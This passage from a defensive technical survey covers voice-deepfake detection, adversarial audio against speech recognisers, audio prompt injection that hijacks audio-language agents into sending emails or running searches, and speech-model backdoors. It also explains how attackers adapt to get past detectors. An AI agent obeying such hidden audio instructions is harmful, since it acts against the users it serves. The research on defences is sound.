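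Many teams combine several detectors. In *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) trained a simple classifier on each of four front ends: WavLM, XLS-R and two networks built to recognise speakers. They then averaged the four probabilities, with weights between 0.225 and 0.30. In the ImageCLEF 2026 contest, this system caught every fake made by the participating teams.

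Kim and colleagues explain the result by saying that a fake has to get past every front end, but a weighted average can let a fake through even when one classifier detects it. If the WavLM classifier gives a 0.99 probability of a fake and the other three each give 0.10, the weighted average is 0.37, which is below a threshold of 0.5. The system also wrongly flagged 11.25% of one set of genuine recordings. The team chose its cut-off by ranking the whole test set, which an operator can't do when calls arrive one at a time.

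### Which traces give a fake away

Nobody tells a countermeasure what to look for, so developers can only partly explain its scores. Singh and colleagues describe the traces they expect from three recent speech generators:

- MeloTTS produces the waveform with a network that can leave faint repeating patterns at high frequencies and unnaturally regular phase (the timing of the sound's component waves).
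- Maya1 works like a language model and predicts codes for a neural audio codec. It outputs seven codes per frame, at three different time scales, which may leave rounding errors or a mismatch between the rhythm and the fine detail.
- Dia2 keeps earlier turns of a conversation in memory and starts to speak after the first few words of text. It therefore avoids the gaps and changes of voice that helped older detectors.

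Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, which has its own detector, and they infer these traces from the generators' designs. They call such traces "poorly understood". Voice conversion often ends with the same kind of waveform generator as synthesis, so it can leave similar traces even though a real person supplied the words and timing.

A detector can also learn differences unrelated to whether a recording is fake. In some older collections, the genuine and fake recordings contain different kinds of noise. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, warn that models trained on such data can learn to treat poor sound quality as a sign of a spoof. Such a model would reject the man at the bus stop because of the traffic noise.

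### What ASVspoof 5 found

The results of ASVspoof 5 cover 53 teams and recordings from nearly 2,000 people, each with their own microphone and room. The main evaluation set contains about 139,000 bona fide recordings and 542,000 spoofs. None of its 16 attacks, seven of which use adversarial filters, appear in the training data.

Wang and colleagues ran the contest under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, teams could train a detector only on the contest's own data. In the open condition they could use models pretrained on other speech, provided that it didn't overlap with the evaluation set. The main measure was a cost:

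cost = 1.90 × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate

The factor of 1.90 follows from the contest's assumptions about spoof rates and costs, described earlier. A detector that rejects 5% of genuine speech and accepts 10% of spoofs has a cost of 0.195. Accepting everything costs 1, so a detector with a cost near 1 is useless. The contest ranked teams by their cost at the best possible threshold. This makes poorly calibrated systems, including some of the leaders, look better than they are.

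Pretrained models reduced the detection cost for synthesis, voice conversion and adversarial attacks. The gain was also large in the second track, where a system had to reject both spoofs and other people's real voices. The lowest detection cost in that track, measured on a related scale, was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one.

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, the oldest technology in the set, which builds sentences by joining fragments of recorded speech. The easiest were two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a neural system on which the better half of the teams had a typical detection cost of 0.33. A likely reason for the reversal is that each fragment in MaryTTS is real speech, so the evidence of spoofing is mostly in the joins.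 A detector trained on a small collection may learn the marks of neural generators but not enough about how one speech sound normally runs into the next. A model pretrained on thousands of hours of speech has had far more examples to learn this from. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the reversal is a good reason to keep old attacks in a test set.

Adversarial filters aimed at spoof detectors raised the cost considerably in the closed condition. Pretraining narrowed the gap without closing it.

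Compression also made detection much worse. Encodec, a neural-network codec, had the largest effect, followed by ordinary codecs on narrowband lines. With Encodec, the best system in the closed condition had a cost of 0.35 and the second best 0.55. In the open condition, the top three were below 0.2, and the median for the better half of the teams was 0.26. That median was below 0.2 for the other types of compression.

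The top five open systems all used wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, and Wang and colleagues worry that detectors are becoming too similar. Two products from different companies may therefore share a front end and make the same mistakes, so it helps operators to ask what a second detector is built on before paying for it as a safeguard.

### The same detectors on other recordings

After the contest, Wang and colleagues invited the five best open teams to run their systems on other collections, and four agreed. Each extra test used 3,000 bona fide recordings and 3,000 fakes. The columns list the teams by contest number, and the figures are equal error rates.

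| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians, from the internet) | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake set | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone set | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |

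The fakes from 2015 and 2019 are older than the ones these systems handled well, so newer technology can't explain the drop. The teams also rank differently across collections. T43 was the best of the four on In-the-Wild and by far the worst on ASVspoof 2019, so a contest ranking is a poor guide to which system will work best on a bank's calls. Real performance could also be worse than the table's figures, because each equal error rate is calculated at the ideal threshold for that collection.

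More varied training data helps only to a point. Wang and colleagues trained a single detector on different combinations of past contest data and tested it on 14 collections. With ASVspoof 5 data alone, the equal error rate was 15.2% over all the collections together and ranged from 1.5% to 25.6% on individual ones. Adding the 2015 data lowered the overall rate to 12.7%, but training on all three editions raised it again to about 14%.

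These collections differ in many ways at once. Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TWINSHIFT*, separated two of them in a small experiment with four detectors, none of which had a pretrained front end. They trained the detectors on fakes from one generator, F5-TTS, and then changed the speakers, the generator or both:

| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Same generator** | 1.0% | 5.2% |
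| **New generator** | 39.6% | 54.8% |

A new generator worsened detection far more than new speakers did. An equal error rate above 50% means the detectors tended to score fakes as more genuine than real speech. Reversing the scores would have worked better, but an operator facing a new generator has no labelled examples from which to discover this.

A larger test with six generators gave similar results, some of which depended on which generator was used for training and which for testing. RawNet2 trained on MeloTTS had an equal error rate of 1.5% on fakes from ParlerTTS and 75% on fakes from OZSpeech. When trained on OZSpeech, whose output is closer to real speech, all four detectors had error rates above 90% on the cruder fakes from MeloTTS. The genuine recordings also changed with the generator in this test, so the generators may not be responsible for the whole effect.

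### When genuine speech looks fake

A neural codec such as Encodec compresses speech with one neural network and uses another to generate a new waveform that resembles the original. Many speech generators finish in almost the same way, with a network called a vocoder that turns a description of the sound into a waveform. The two processes leave similar traces, so a countermeasure can misclassify a customer's live speech as synthetic if it has passed through a neural codec. Wang and colleagues add that neural speech enhancement, such as noise removal, might have the same effect.

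ASVspoof 5 labels recordings by their origin, so a person's speech remains bona fide after compression, and only synthesis or conversion makes a recording a spoof. A bank needs this definition, but it weakens one of the most useful cues for detection, because genuine speech compressed with a neural codec also shows signs of a generated waveform. If a bank's app used the same codec as a speech generator such as Maya1, the overlap could be almost complete, because the same final network would produce both the customer's audio and the clone's. The detector would then have to rely on differences in how the two speak.

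Developers can add genuine speech that has passed through codecs to the training data, labelled as bona fide. This should reduce false rejections, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to traces that would have exposed some fakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many honest callers use such codecs. The operator can find out by logging the codec and enhancement software used on each call and measuring false rejections for each combination. If the customer's app causes the problem, a second capture won't help unless the customer turns off noise suppression or uses another channel.

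### Fakes played through a loudspeaker

Playing fake speech into a microphone adds traces of the loudspeaker and the room, but it can also remove or mask the traces of synthesis. To measure this, Müller and colleagues recorded 132.5 hours of genuine and synthetic speech played through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The recordings cover six languages, and the synthetic speech came from four generators.

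All six publicly available detectors tested did worse on the replayed audio. The equal error rate of the best design, which combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. After this design was retrained on several datasets, the best version had an error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% after replay.

Almost all of the drop in accuracy after replay was on fake speech. At a fixed threshold, the retrained detector caught every original fake from a generator called XTTS v2 but only 59.4% of them after replay. Its accuracy on genuine speech fell only from 98.3% to 97.7%.

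In the second figure, replayed recordings of real people count as bona fide, because Müller and colleagues were testing whether the detector could recognise synthetic speech. A bank would count them as spoofs, since a thief could make one by taping a customer, and the detector accepted nearly 98% of them. ASVspoof 5 doesn't test replay detection either, because its attacks are synthetic and converted speech. An operator worried about replay needs a detector trained on replayed genuine speech, or other evidence that a live person is at the microphone.

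Noise picked up during replay seems to explain little of the drop. When Müller and colleagues added artificial noise to the original files, at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 to 40 dB, accuracy changed by about three percentage points at most, and for one generator it went up. The echo and colouring that a room and a loudspeaker add seem to matter more. A result from the ImageCLEF contest is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues also entered its section for making fakes, and their winning entry, which had light artificial reverberation, got past other teams' detectors 61% of the time. They didn't submit an otherwise identical entry without reverberation, so the size of its effect is unknown.

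Adding echo to a detector's training data can reduce its errors. Müller and colleagues recorded each setup's impulse response, which captures how the room and the equipment change a sound, and applied these responses to the training data. The error rate fell from 18.2% to about 11% on replayed audio and from 4.7% to 2.2% on the original files. But the responses came from the same 109 setups as the test recordings, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a room the detector wasn't trained on.

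Detection was also less accurate on poorer recordings, with a correlation of 0.51 between accuracy and a standard measure of sound quality. When the signal checks find noise or echo, a score that suggests bona fide speech is therefore less reliable, and asking the speaker to move somewhere quieter could help the countermeasure as well as the recogniser.

### Fakes sent through a call

Companies that make calling software don't publish all the details of how it cleans up and compresses speech. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, measured the combined effect by sending genuine and fake speech in English and Chinese through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. They fed the audio to the sending computer through a virtual device, so the study tests injected audio, with no loudspeaker or room involved.

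A wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector trained on original audio files had an equal error rate of 5.4% on such files and 13.8% on average after an internet call. Zoom raised the rate only to 6.8%, while Telegram raised it to 19.1% and the Chinese service QQ to 20.4%. A claim that a detector works on internet calls is therefore too vague for a buyer to accept without asking which service the developer tested.

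The difference matters a lot when spoofs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls are spoofs. At an error rate of 5.4%, the detector flags 47 spoofs and 51 genuine calls, so about half of its alarms are correct. At an error rate of 13.8%, it flags 43 spoofs and 131 genuine calls, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct.

Detectors trained on eight public collections did much worse, with average error rates of 34% to 49% after a call, but the calls were not the main reason. The detector trained on ASVspoof 5 already had an error rate of 42.5% on the original files, and transmission raised it to 44.9%. Most of its errors must come from the new generators, languages and recordings.

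Training on call recordings reduced the average error after a call to 8.4% but raised the error on original files to 9.6%. To do well on both, Xue and colleagues used the fact that they had each recording before and after its call. They noticed that a call changes the features of individual slices a lot, but changes the average over a whole phoneme (a single speech sound such as "f") much less. So they trained the detector to classify both versions correctly and to give each phoneme similar features in both:

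loss = ½ × (error on original + error on call version) + λ × (difference between phoneme features)

The number λ sets how much weight the similarity gets. The method lowered the error rate to 4.8% on original files and 6.8% after calls, but the rate was still 10.2% on VooV, a service absent from the training data. Averaged over original and call versions, the error rate was 3.9% for clean speech and between 9.3% and 13.4% with background sound such as a café, rain or echo. The test used two computers, and Xue and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the variety of real phones, headsets and people.

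### Do detectors know when they are likely to be wrong?

Because new kinds of fake cause so many errors, operators would benefit from a countermeasure that signals when it is uncertain. An ordinary softmax probability is a poor measure of this uncertainty, as it is in recognisers. *FADEL* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an output that separates how strongly the evidence favours genuine or spoofed speech from how much evidence there is.

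Their network outputs two numbers that can't be negative: the evidence for bona fide speech and the evidence for a spoof. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible pair of probabilities is. If S is the sum of the two parameters, then:

- the probability of each class is its α divided by S;
- the uncertainty is 2 divided by S.

| Evidence for bona fide | Evidence for spoof | Probability of bona fide | Uncertainty |
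|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

A softmax could give 0.50 for both of the last two captures. Here, the operator can see that one contains strong but conflicting evidence and the other contains none.

During training, the penalty for each recording is ψ(S) − ψ(α), where α belongs to the correct class and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Leaving aside the weights that balance the two classes, the first capture in the table would have a penalty of 0.05 if it was bona fide and 3.55 if it was a spoof. With no evidence for either class, the penalty is 1, so training penalizes a confident error more heavily than a lack of evidence. But these penalties apply only to training recordings, so they don't ensure that the network will produce little evidence when it processes a kind of spoof it wasn't trained on.

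Kang and colleagues trained on six attacks from ASVspoof 2019 and tested on 13 others. Averaged over three runs, the method cut AASIST's equal error rate from 1.47% to 1.21%. On ASVspoof 2021, the rate fell from 8.08% to 5.60%. They also report a strong correlation between the average uncertainty for each of the 13 attacks and the error rate, except for three attacks. They don't give a coefficient, and excluding three of 13 points would strengthen most correlations. More importantly, an operator has to decide on individual captures, and an average for each attack doesn't show whether uncertainty identifies the ones the detector gets wrong.

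*From Scores to Evidence* (September 2026) tests individual captures and records several measurements for each one. The two most useful are an ordinary detector's score and a vote among the ten most similar recordings in a labelled reference collection. When the paper tests a family of spoofs, it removes that family from the collection, so the vote has to rely on other kinds of fakes.

On 4,080 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 development set, the equal error rate was 21.2% for the ordinary detector and 15.8% for the vote. A fixed average that also included a weak watermark test had a rate of 11.9%, and a trained combination of all the measurements had a rate of 8.4%. The best of 22 detectors built on WavLM reached 6.7% without any of these methods, although the median of the 22 was 9.6%.

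The record can show why a recording was accepted or rejected. In one spoof, the detector rated the speech as almost certainly genuine, but all the evidence from similar recordings indicated a fake, and the combined score correctly rejected it. In another spoof, the detector was right, but the similar recordings were misleading and the combined score was wrong. The detector and the similar recordings clearly disagreed in both cases, but the disagreement didn't show which was right.

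The paper then asked which sign of doubt would be most useful to a reviewer who could check only 20% of the recordings. It used the fixed average, whose errors number about 486 at that error rate:

| How the reviewer chooses recordings | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Score closest to the threshold | 61.5% |
| Furthest from the reference recordings | 24.3% |
| At random | 20.0% |
| Largest disagreement between measurements | 18.5% |

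Closeness to the threshold was about three times as useful as random choice for finding errors. Distance from known recordings, which should reveal a new kind of attack, was barely better than chance, and disagreement was slightly worse. So doubt did track error on unseen attacks, but mostly because borderline scores are more often wrong. Even then, 38.5% of the errors were outside the fifth of recordings closest to the threshold, and a system that asked for a second capture only after a borderline score would have acted on those without asking for one.

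These figures are also somewhat generous, because *From Scores to Evidence* set the threshold on the same recordings it used for the test. Neither that paper nor *FADEL* measured doubt on fakes replayed through a loudspeaker or sent through a calling app, so an operator who plans to rely on it in those conditions has to test it first.

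## Detecting audio crafted to fool the model

Adversarial audio can get past a spoofing countermeasure because the voice in it may be the customer's own live speech. Suppose a customer tells the voice agent to pay Anna fifteen pounds while a video with adversarially altered music plays in the room. The music sounds ordinary to her, but the recogniser receives it together with her voice and outputs an instruction she never gave. The attacks in this section change the words a recogniser outputs or the action an agent takes, unlike the adversarial filters in ASVspoof 5, which helped fake voices pass voice checks.

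### Why a small change can move the output

One second of 16 kHz audio is 16,000 numbers. Suppose a tiny change to any one of them moves the model's score for a wrong word up or down by 0.0005. Random noise moves the score up at some points and down at others, so the effects mostly cancel and the typical total is about 0.06. An attacker who chooses each change so that it raises the score gets a total of 8, which is enough to overturn a word the model had given a probability of 99.9%. Real models don't simply add up their inputs, but this is roughly why a calculated change does so much more than noise of the same loudness.

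Some attackers want particular words in the transcript, and others only want it to be wrong. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack of the second kind, meant to help dissidents evade automated phone surveillance. The attack removes faint parts of the sound that recognisers rely on and people mostly ignore. Listeners transcribed 98% of the original clips correctly and 90% of the altered ones. The paper treats this difference as insignificant only because it uses a strict 1% cut-off (the p-value was 0.024), so people probably do notice something. Some of the altered clips still fooled recognisers after passing through a mobile phone call, so an operator can't count on the line's compression to remove an attack.

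The arithmetic also suggests a way to detect crafted audio. If compression reverses the effect of a quarter of the 16,000 changes, the total falls from 8 to 4, and the right word may score highest again. The transcript of ordinary speech doesn't depend on such a precise arrangement, so it should stay the same after a small disturbance. Most detectors therefore disturb something and check whether the transcript changes.

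A slight disturbance can also change the transcript of honest speech if the recording is poor, as it may be when the man at the bus stop calls over traffic noise. A failed test shows that the transcript is unreliable, which is a good reason not to make a payment based on it, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked the system.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, disturb a recording by cutting it short. The recogniser transcribes the whole capture, then transcribes the first half again on its own. The detector compares the second transcript with the matching part of the first, using the word error rate:

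WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference, which here is the first half of the full transcript.

In this example, two captures each produce a ten-word command. The genuine one produces "please pay anna fifteen pounds from my current account today". The crafted one sounds like music with someone talking over it, but the recogniser outputs "please send all my savings to the new account today".

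| | Honest capture | Crafted capture |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the full transcript | please pay anna fifteen pounds | please send all my savings |
| First half transcribed alone | please pay anna fifteen pound | please sent almost |
| Errors | 1 substitution | 2 substitutions, 2 deletions |
| Word error rate | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |

The genuine capture has an error because the cut removed the end of a word. With a limit of 50%, the system would accept the first capture and query the second.

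Transcripts of real crafted clips change in much the same way when the clip is cut. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the full clip was transcribed as a request to cancel a medical appointment, and the first half alone as "he goes cancer". On two collections of English speech, the test separated crafted from ordinary recordings with an AUROC of 0.93 and 0.94. The recogniser they used is now old, but the method still works. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four types of recogniser and measured an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.96, with Whisper at the upper end.

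The test adds about half the computation of a transcription. Its bigger drawback is that it needs a sentence to cut. Pizarro and colleagues had to leave out recordings of one or two words because the method failed on them completely. A voice agent that reads back a payment and waits for "yes" gets such a recording just before the payment goes through.

### Disturbing the sound or the model

The operator can also keep the recording at full length but compress it, filter it, round its values or resample it, then transcribe it again and compare the transcripts. Yang and colleagues tested several of these changes against an attack on a model that recognises single-word commands. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on the unchanged clips and 2% to 3% of the time after rounding, smoothing or halving the sampling rate.

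These changes can also damage genuine speech. Halving the sampling rate multiplied transcription errors by 3.9 on clean audiobook recordings, but by only 1.13 on a second collection. On a narrowband telephone call, the same change does almost nothing because the line has already removed everything above 4 kHz. A check copied from a study of 16 kHz recordings may therefore have no effect for half of an operator's customers.

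A related method, noise flooding, adds more and more random noise until the transcript changes. It assumes that the transcript of crafted audio changes at a different noise level from that of ordinary audio. The method needs many transcriptions, and Pizarro and colleagues measured an average of 7.36 seconds per recording on a fast graphics processor, which is a long delay in a phone call.

A system can also run the unaltered audio through a second recogniser and compare the two transcripts. Abdullah and colleagues measured how often clips altered to fool one recogniser also fooled another. Clips made for DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, fooled two Google recognisers only 3% and 7% of the time. But clips made for Google's telephone recogniser, the hardest to fool, worked on DeepSpeech 87% of the time and on three others 42% to 83% of the time. An attacker can therefore improve the odds by preparing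 the audio against the available recogniser that is hardest to fool. These figures don't show how often a comparison would miss the attack, since two recognisers that both mishear a clip may output different wrong words. An attacker who wants a particular payment must make both output the same false instruction, which is harder.

The main drawback of this comparison, apart from having to run a second recogniser, is that the two will sometimes disagree on genuine audio. If each recogniser gets 4% of words wrong and the errors are independent, at least one of them makes a mistake in 56% of ten-word commands. Comparing only the amount and the payee, the words that matter most in a payment, reduces that to 15% if each is a single word.

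The recogniser's own probabilities offer a cheaper signal. *DistriBlock* (2023) looks at how the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at each step. One of its measures is the average entropy:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ pₜᵢ log pₜᵢ

Here pₜᵢ is the probability of token i at step t, and T is the number of steps. A step with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, and one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.95. The operator measures the average entropy of each genuine recording in a set, fits a bell curve to these averages, and flags any capture whose average falls far outside it. In Pizarro and colleagues' comparison, this was the most accurate method overall, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. It adds almost no computation, but the operator needs every token's probability, which many commercial services don't provide.

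Pizarro and colleagues' own method changes the precision of the model's arithmetic. Software can store each number in 32 bits or in one of two 16-bit formats, and the rounding differs slightly between them. The recogniser transcribes the capture once in each format, and the score is the average word error rate over all pairs of transcripts:

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ WER(transcript i, transcript j)

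K is the number of formats. Three formats give three pairs. If two transcripts of a ten-word command agree and the third differs from both in three words, the score is (0 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 20%. Benign recordings averaged 0.17% on one recogniser, with a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points, so 20% would stand out clearly.

The check took 0.08 seconds per recording. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on two types of recogniser but only 0.75 to 0.86 on the other two, one of which was Whisper. The unaltered test recordings were clean audiobook speech, so these comparisons don't measure how many false alarms an operator would get from people at bus stops.

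Operators could also pick a format at random for each capture and skip the comparison. This adds no overhead, but between 34% and 88% of the attacks on English recordings still produced exactly the words the attacker wanted. It can also reduce accuracy on clean recordings, where one recogniser's error rate rose from 2.9% to 5.75% in an unfamiliar format.

### Attackers who know the check

Every result so far, apart from the comparison of recognisers, comes from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. A serious attacker will try to find out which check a bank uses and design the audio to pass it. Checks that change the sound do badly against such attacks. When Yang and colleagues built the rounding, smoothing or resampling into the attack, it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time.

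The attacker had to make the alteration louder for it to survive rounding, raising its peak from about 1.6% to 28% of the speech's peak on the audiobook recordings. A person might notice that, but no person is listening when an automated agent takes the call.

The comparison of part and whole was harder to beat. Two attempts to get around it mostly failed. A third, in which the attacker prepared the clip to give consistent readings at the halfway cut, reduced the AUROC to 0.61, but the AUROC was 0.96 when the detector cut the same clips at two-thirds. An attacker who prepared for three possible cuts kept the AUROC between 0.63 and 0.67 at those cuts, but a cut at a random point still gave 0.79. Operators using this test should therefore choose a new random cut for every capture, which takes no extra effort.

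| Check | Extra work per capture | What the operator needs | AUROC, unprepared attacker | AUROC, attacker who knows the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part against whole, cut at half | About half a transcription | Transcripts | 0.81–0.96 | 0.61 |
| Token probabilities | Very little | Probabilities of all tokens | 0.94–0.99 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Numerical precision | Two more transcriptions | Control over the model's arithmetic | 0.75–0.98 | 0.47–0.48 |

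The values in the last column come from different recordings and recognisers (an old English recogniser for the first row, newer German ones for the others), so comparing values within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing.

*DistriBlock* reports more favorable results for its own method, with attacks adapted to it either still easy to detect or so noisy that filtering the audio and comparing transcripts would catch them. The later figures of 0.68 to 0.70 come from Pizarro and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *DistriBlock*, and the noise in those attacks was moderate. The newer result is the better basis for planning.

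Combining checks forces an attacker to pass all of them at once. When Pizarro and colleagues measured entropy in all three number formats, an informed attacker could still reduce the AUROC to about 0.5, but only by adding much more noise. The noise had roughly 44% to 113% of the power of the speech, depending on the recogniser. They conclude that a human listener would easily notice it. An automated system has to rely on the signal-to-noise check instead, so that check should run on every capture, and a low ratio should count as evidence of an attack as well as of a bad line.

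Attackers can sometimes evade a defence without knowing about it. Abdullah and colleagues made 266 altered clips for the part-and-whole test, discarded the 20% that produced no transcript, and compared the rest with 534 ordinary clips. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, even though nothing in their attack targets this test. The test probably fails because it detects false sentences that hold together only when the recogniser has the whole clip, and this attack doesn't create one. It damages individual sounds, and the recogniser mistranscribes a damaged word in much the same way in half the clip as in the whole. For a payment, this kind of attack resembles an ordinary transcription error, and reading back the amount and payee protects against both.

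### Hidden instructions for audio-language models

Voice agents increasingly use audio-language models, which take in sound and text together and can produce an answer or call other software without making a transcript first. These models don't firmly separate recordings they should analyse from instructions they should follow. For example, a recogniser built on a language model can already translate when the audio contains the words "please translate". Adversarial audio can carry instructions that no person in the room can hear.

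*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack by someone other than the user. The attacker might alter a voicemail that a customer then uploads for a summary, or might take part in an online meeting where an assistant is taking notes. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. The alteration to the audio resembles the natural echo of a room.

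Chen and colleagues tested an attack on 13 models. With user requests it hadn't been prepared for, the attack succeeded on average 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of misbehaviour. They then sent clips that had worked on open models to three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. The agents carried out unauthorised actions, such as running web searches or sending emails, in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. The agent with the lowest rate had the same audio front end as the model the attackers had used, but a different language model. The attack requires full access to some model, so these rates apply to agents closely related to an open model.

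The usual defences had little effect on the attacks. Adding a warning with examples to the model's instructions lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most types of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of benign recordings. This check worked best when the answer was openly malicious and almost never worked when the model refused to help.

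Consistency tests were weaker here than on speech recognisers. WaveGuard, a 2021 detector, compares a recogniser's transcripts before and after rounding, resampling or filtering the audio. Chen and colleagues adapted it to compare the model's output scores, and its AUROC stayed below 0.6. Hiding part of the audio from the model worked better, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85, but the equal error rate was still 21% to 36%. Crafted audio affects the model so strongly that hiding some of it often changes the output little, while the method relies on that effect being easy to disrupt.

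What did work was looking at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word of the answer draws on each part of the input. The detector subtracts the weights on the user's request from the weights on the recording:

D = W(recording) − W(request)

In a hijacked answer, the model attends more to the recording and less to the request than usual. A simple classifier trained on these differences caught 93% of the crafted clips (recall), and 98% of the clips it flagged were crafted (precision).

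An attacker who knew about this detector could limit how much attention the crafted audio drew. Recall then fell to 0.69, so the detector would miss 310 of every 1,000 crafted clips instead of 70. Precision fell to 0.90, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

As with spoof detectors, a smaller share of alarms is correct when attacks are rare. If half the test clips were crafted, the precision of 0.98 would fall to about 0.05 in a service where one clip in 1,000 is crafted. The operator also has to run the model in-house, because commercial services rarely expose attention weights.

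Chen and colleagues also found some resistance that nobody had designed as a defence. In one test, the attack was meant to make the model read a user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. It worked 95% and 83% of the time on two models but only 59% on a third, Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending. That is a bigger effect than the warnings had. A hijacked model may skip this step, so the software that sends the email or makes the payment should require confirmation itself, preferably through a channel that the recording can't influence.

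### Backdoors and the price of checking

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants by corrupting some of a model's training data. The model works normally until a particular trigger appears in the sound, so testing it on ordinary speech won't reveal the backdoor.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggers with two opposite tests. The first makes 11 mild changes to the capture, such as adding noise or echo. These shouldn't change the answer to trigger-free speech, but they may stop a delicate trigger from working. The second mixes the capture with other people's speech 15 times. This should change the answer, but a strong trigger may keep it the same. The detector learns the normal pattern from trigger-free recordings, so it needs no examples of attacks.

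Across seven backdoors in a speaker recognition model, STEP had an average AUROC of 0.98 and an equal error rate of 4.5%. Each test alone did poorly against some triggers. For instance, the mixing test had an AUROC of 0.57, little better than chance, against a trigger based on emotional tone.

This takes 26 extra passes through the model per capture. The system can run them in parallel, so the caller needn't wait 26 times as long, but the operator still pays for the computing. That expense may be reasonable when a small speaker verification model checks a large transfer, but hardly when a big language model has to run the passes on every turn of a conversation. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested speaker recognition, speaker verification and short commands, and they leave speech-to-text and informed attackers to future work.

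The problem looks worst in speech-to-text. *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that changes a single word in the transcript and leaves the rest correct, so "denied" can become "allowed". It worked 89.3% of the time on average across four recognisers and two languages. Removing non-speech sections defeated an older backdoor whose trigger was outside the speech, but this one places its trigger on top of a word.

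Nafez and colleagues also tried a consistency test designed for their own attack. They added noise to each word separately, 1,000 times per word, and measured how much the transcript varied. This takes about 10,000 transcriptions for a ten-word sentence. The test couldn't distinguish words with a trigger from words without one because their average entropies were too close, at 0.92 and 0.99 respectively. Compression and resampling weren't reliable defenses either.

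On average, four methods of retraining the recogniser to forget the backdoor reduced the attack's success rate from 89.3% to 29.1%, but they also raised the word error rate on clean speech from 21.5% to 45.0%. Few operators could accept that many errors. It makes more sense to find out where a model and its training data came from before using it, and to compare its transcripts with those of a second recogniser from a different source, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

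### When a second capture removes the crafted sound

The experiments above tested single recordings, so we have to infer the effect of recording again from how the attacks work. Recording again is most likely to help when the crafted sound comes from something brief in the room. If the customer's video has finished by the time the agent asks again, the second recording should contain only her voice, without the false instruction. The agent can make this more likely by asking her to pause anything that is playing.

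Many attacks also require a long computation specific to one recording. Chen and colleagues needed 32 minutes of computing to alter a one-minute clip for the smallest model they tested. An attacker can't repeat that in the few seconds before the customer speaks again, and an alteration computed for her first sentence probably won't work on her second.

Some crafted clips are prepared once and then work with requests the attacker has never heard. If crafted music plays on a loop in a shop, every capture made there contains it, so asking a bank customer to repeat her request gives the attack another chance. She would have to move away from the loudspeaker or finish the request in the bank's app.

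Injection is worse because the attacker can add the same alteration to every new recording. The customer therefore needs a different device or channel. In an online meeting, the equivalent step is to mute the participant whose audio contains the alteration.

When the audio is an uploaded voicemail, the system can't ask the speaker to repeat the message, and uploading the same file again gives the same audio. A new copy from the original source helps only if someone altered the first copy after it left that source.

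If a passing sound triggered a backdoor in the model, the second capture will not contain that sound, so the new transcript may well be correct. The backdoor is still in the model, however, so an operator who sees two different transcripts of the same request should keep both recordings for investigation, even if the second transcript looks fine.

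## Checking whether the source, the words and the situation are plausible

The detectors described so far look for traces that an attacker has left in the recording. An operator can also compare the recording with facts that are harder for the attacker to change: how a mouth makes sound, what the service can do, and which phone the customer normally uses. Even when a cloned voice has no audible flaw, it may be played through a loudspeaker, the request may be impossible, or the call may come from an unknown phone. These checks can't prove that a request is genuine, because a competent impostor makes ordinary requests. They can also raise suspicion about honest customers, who sometimes make odd requests.

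### Could a live mouth have made this sound?

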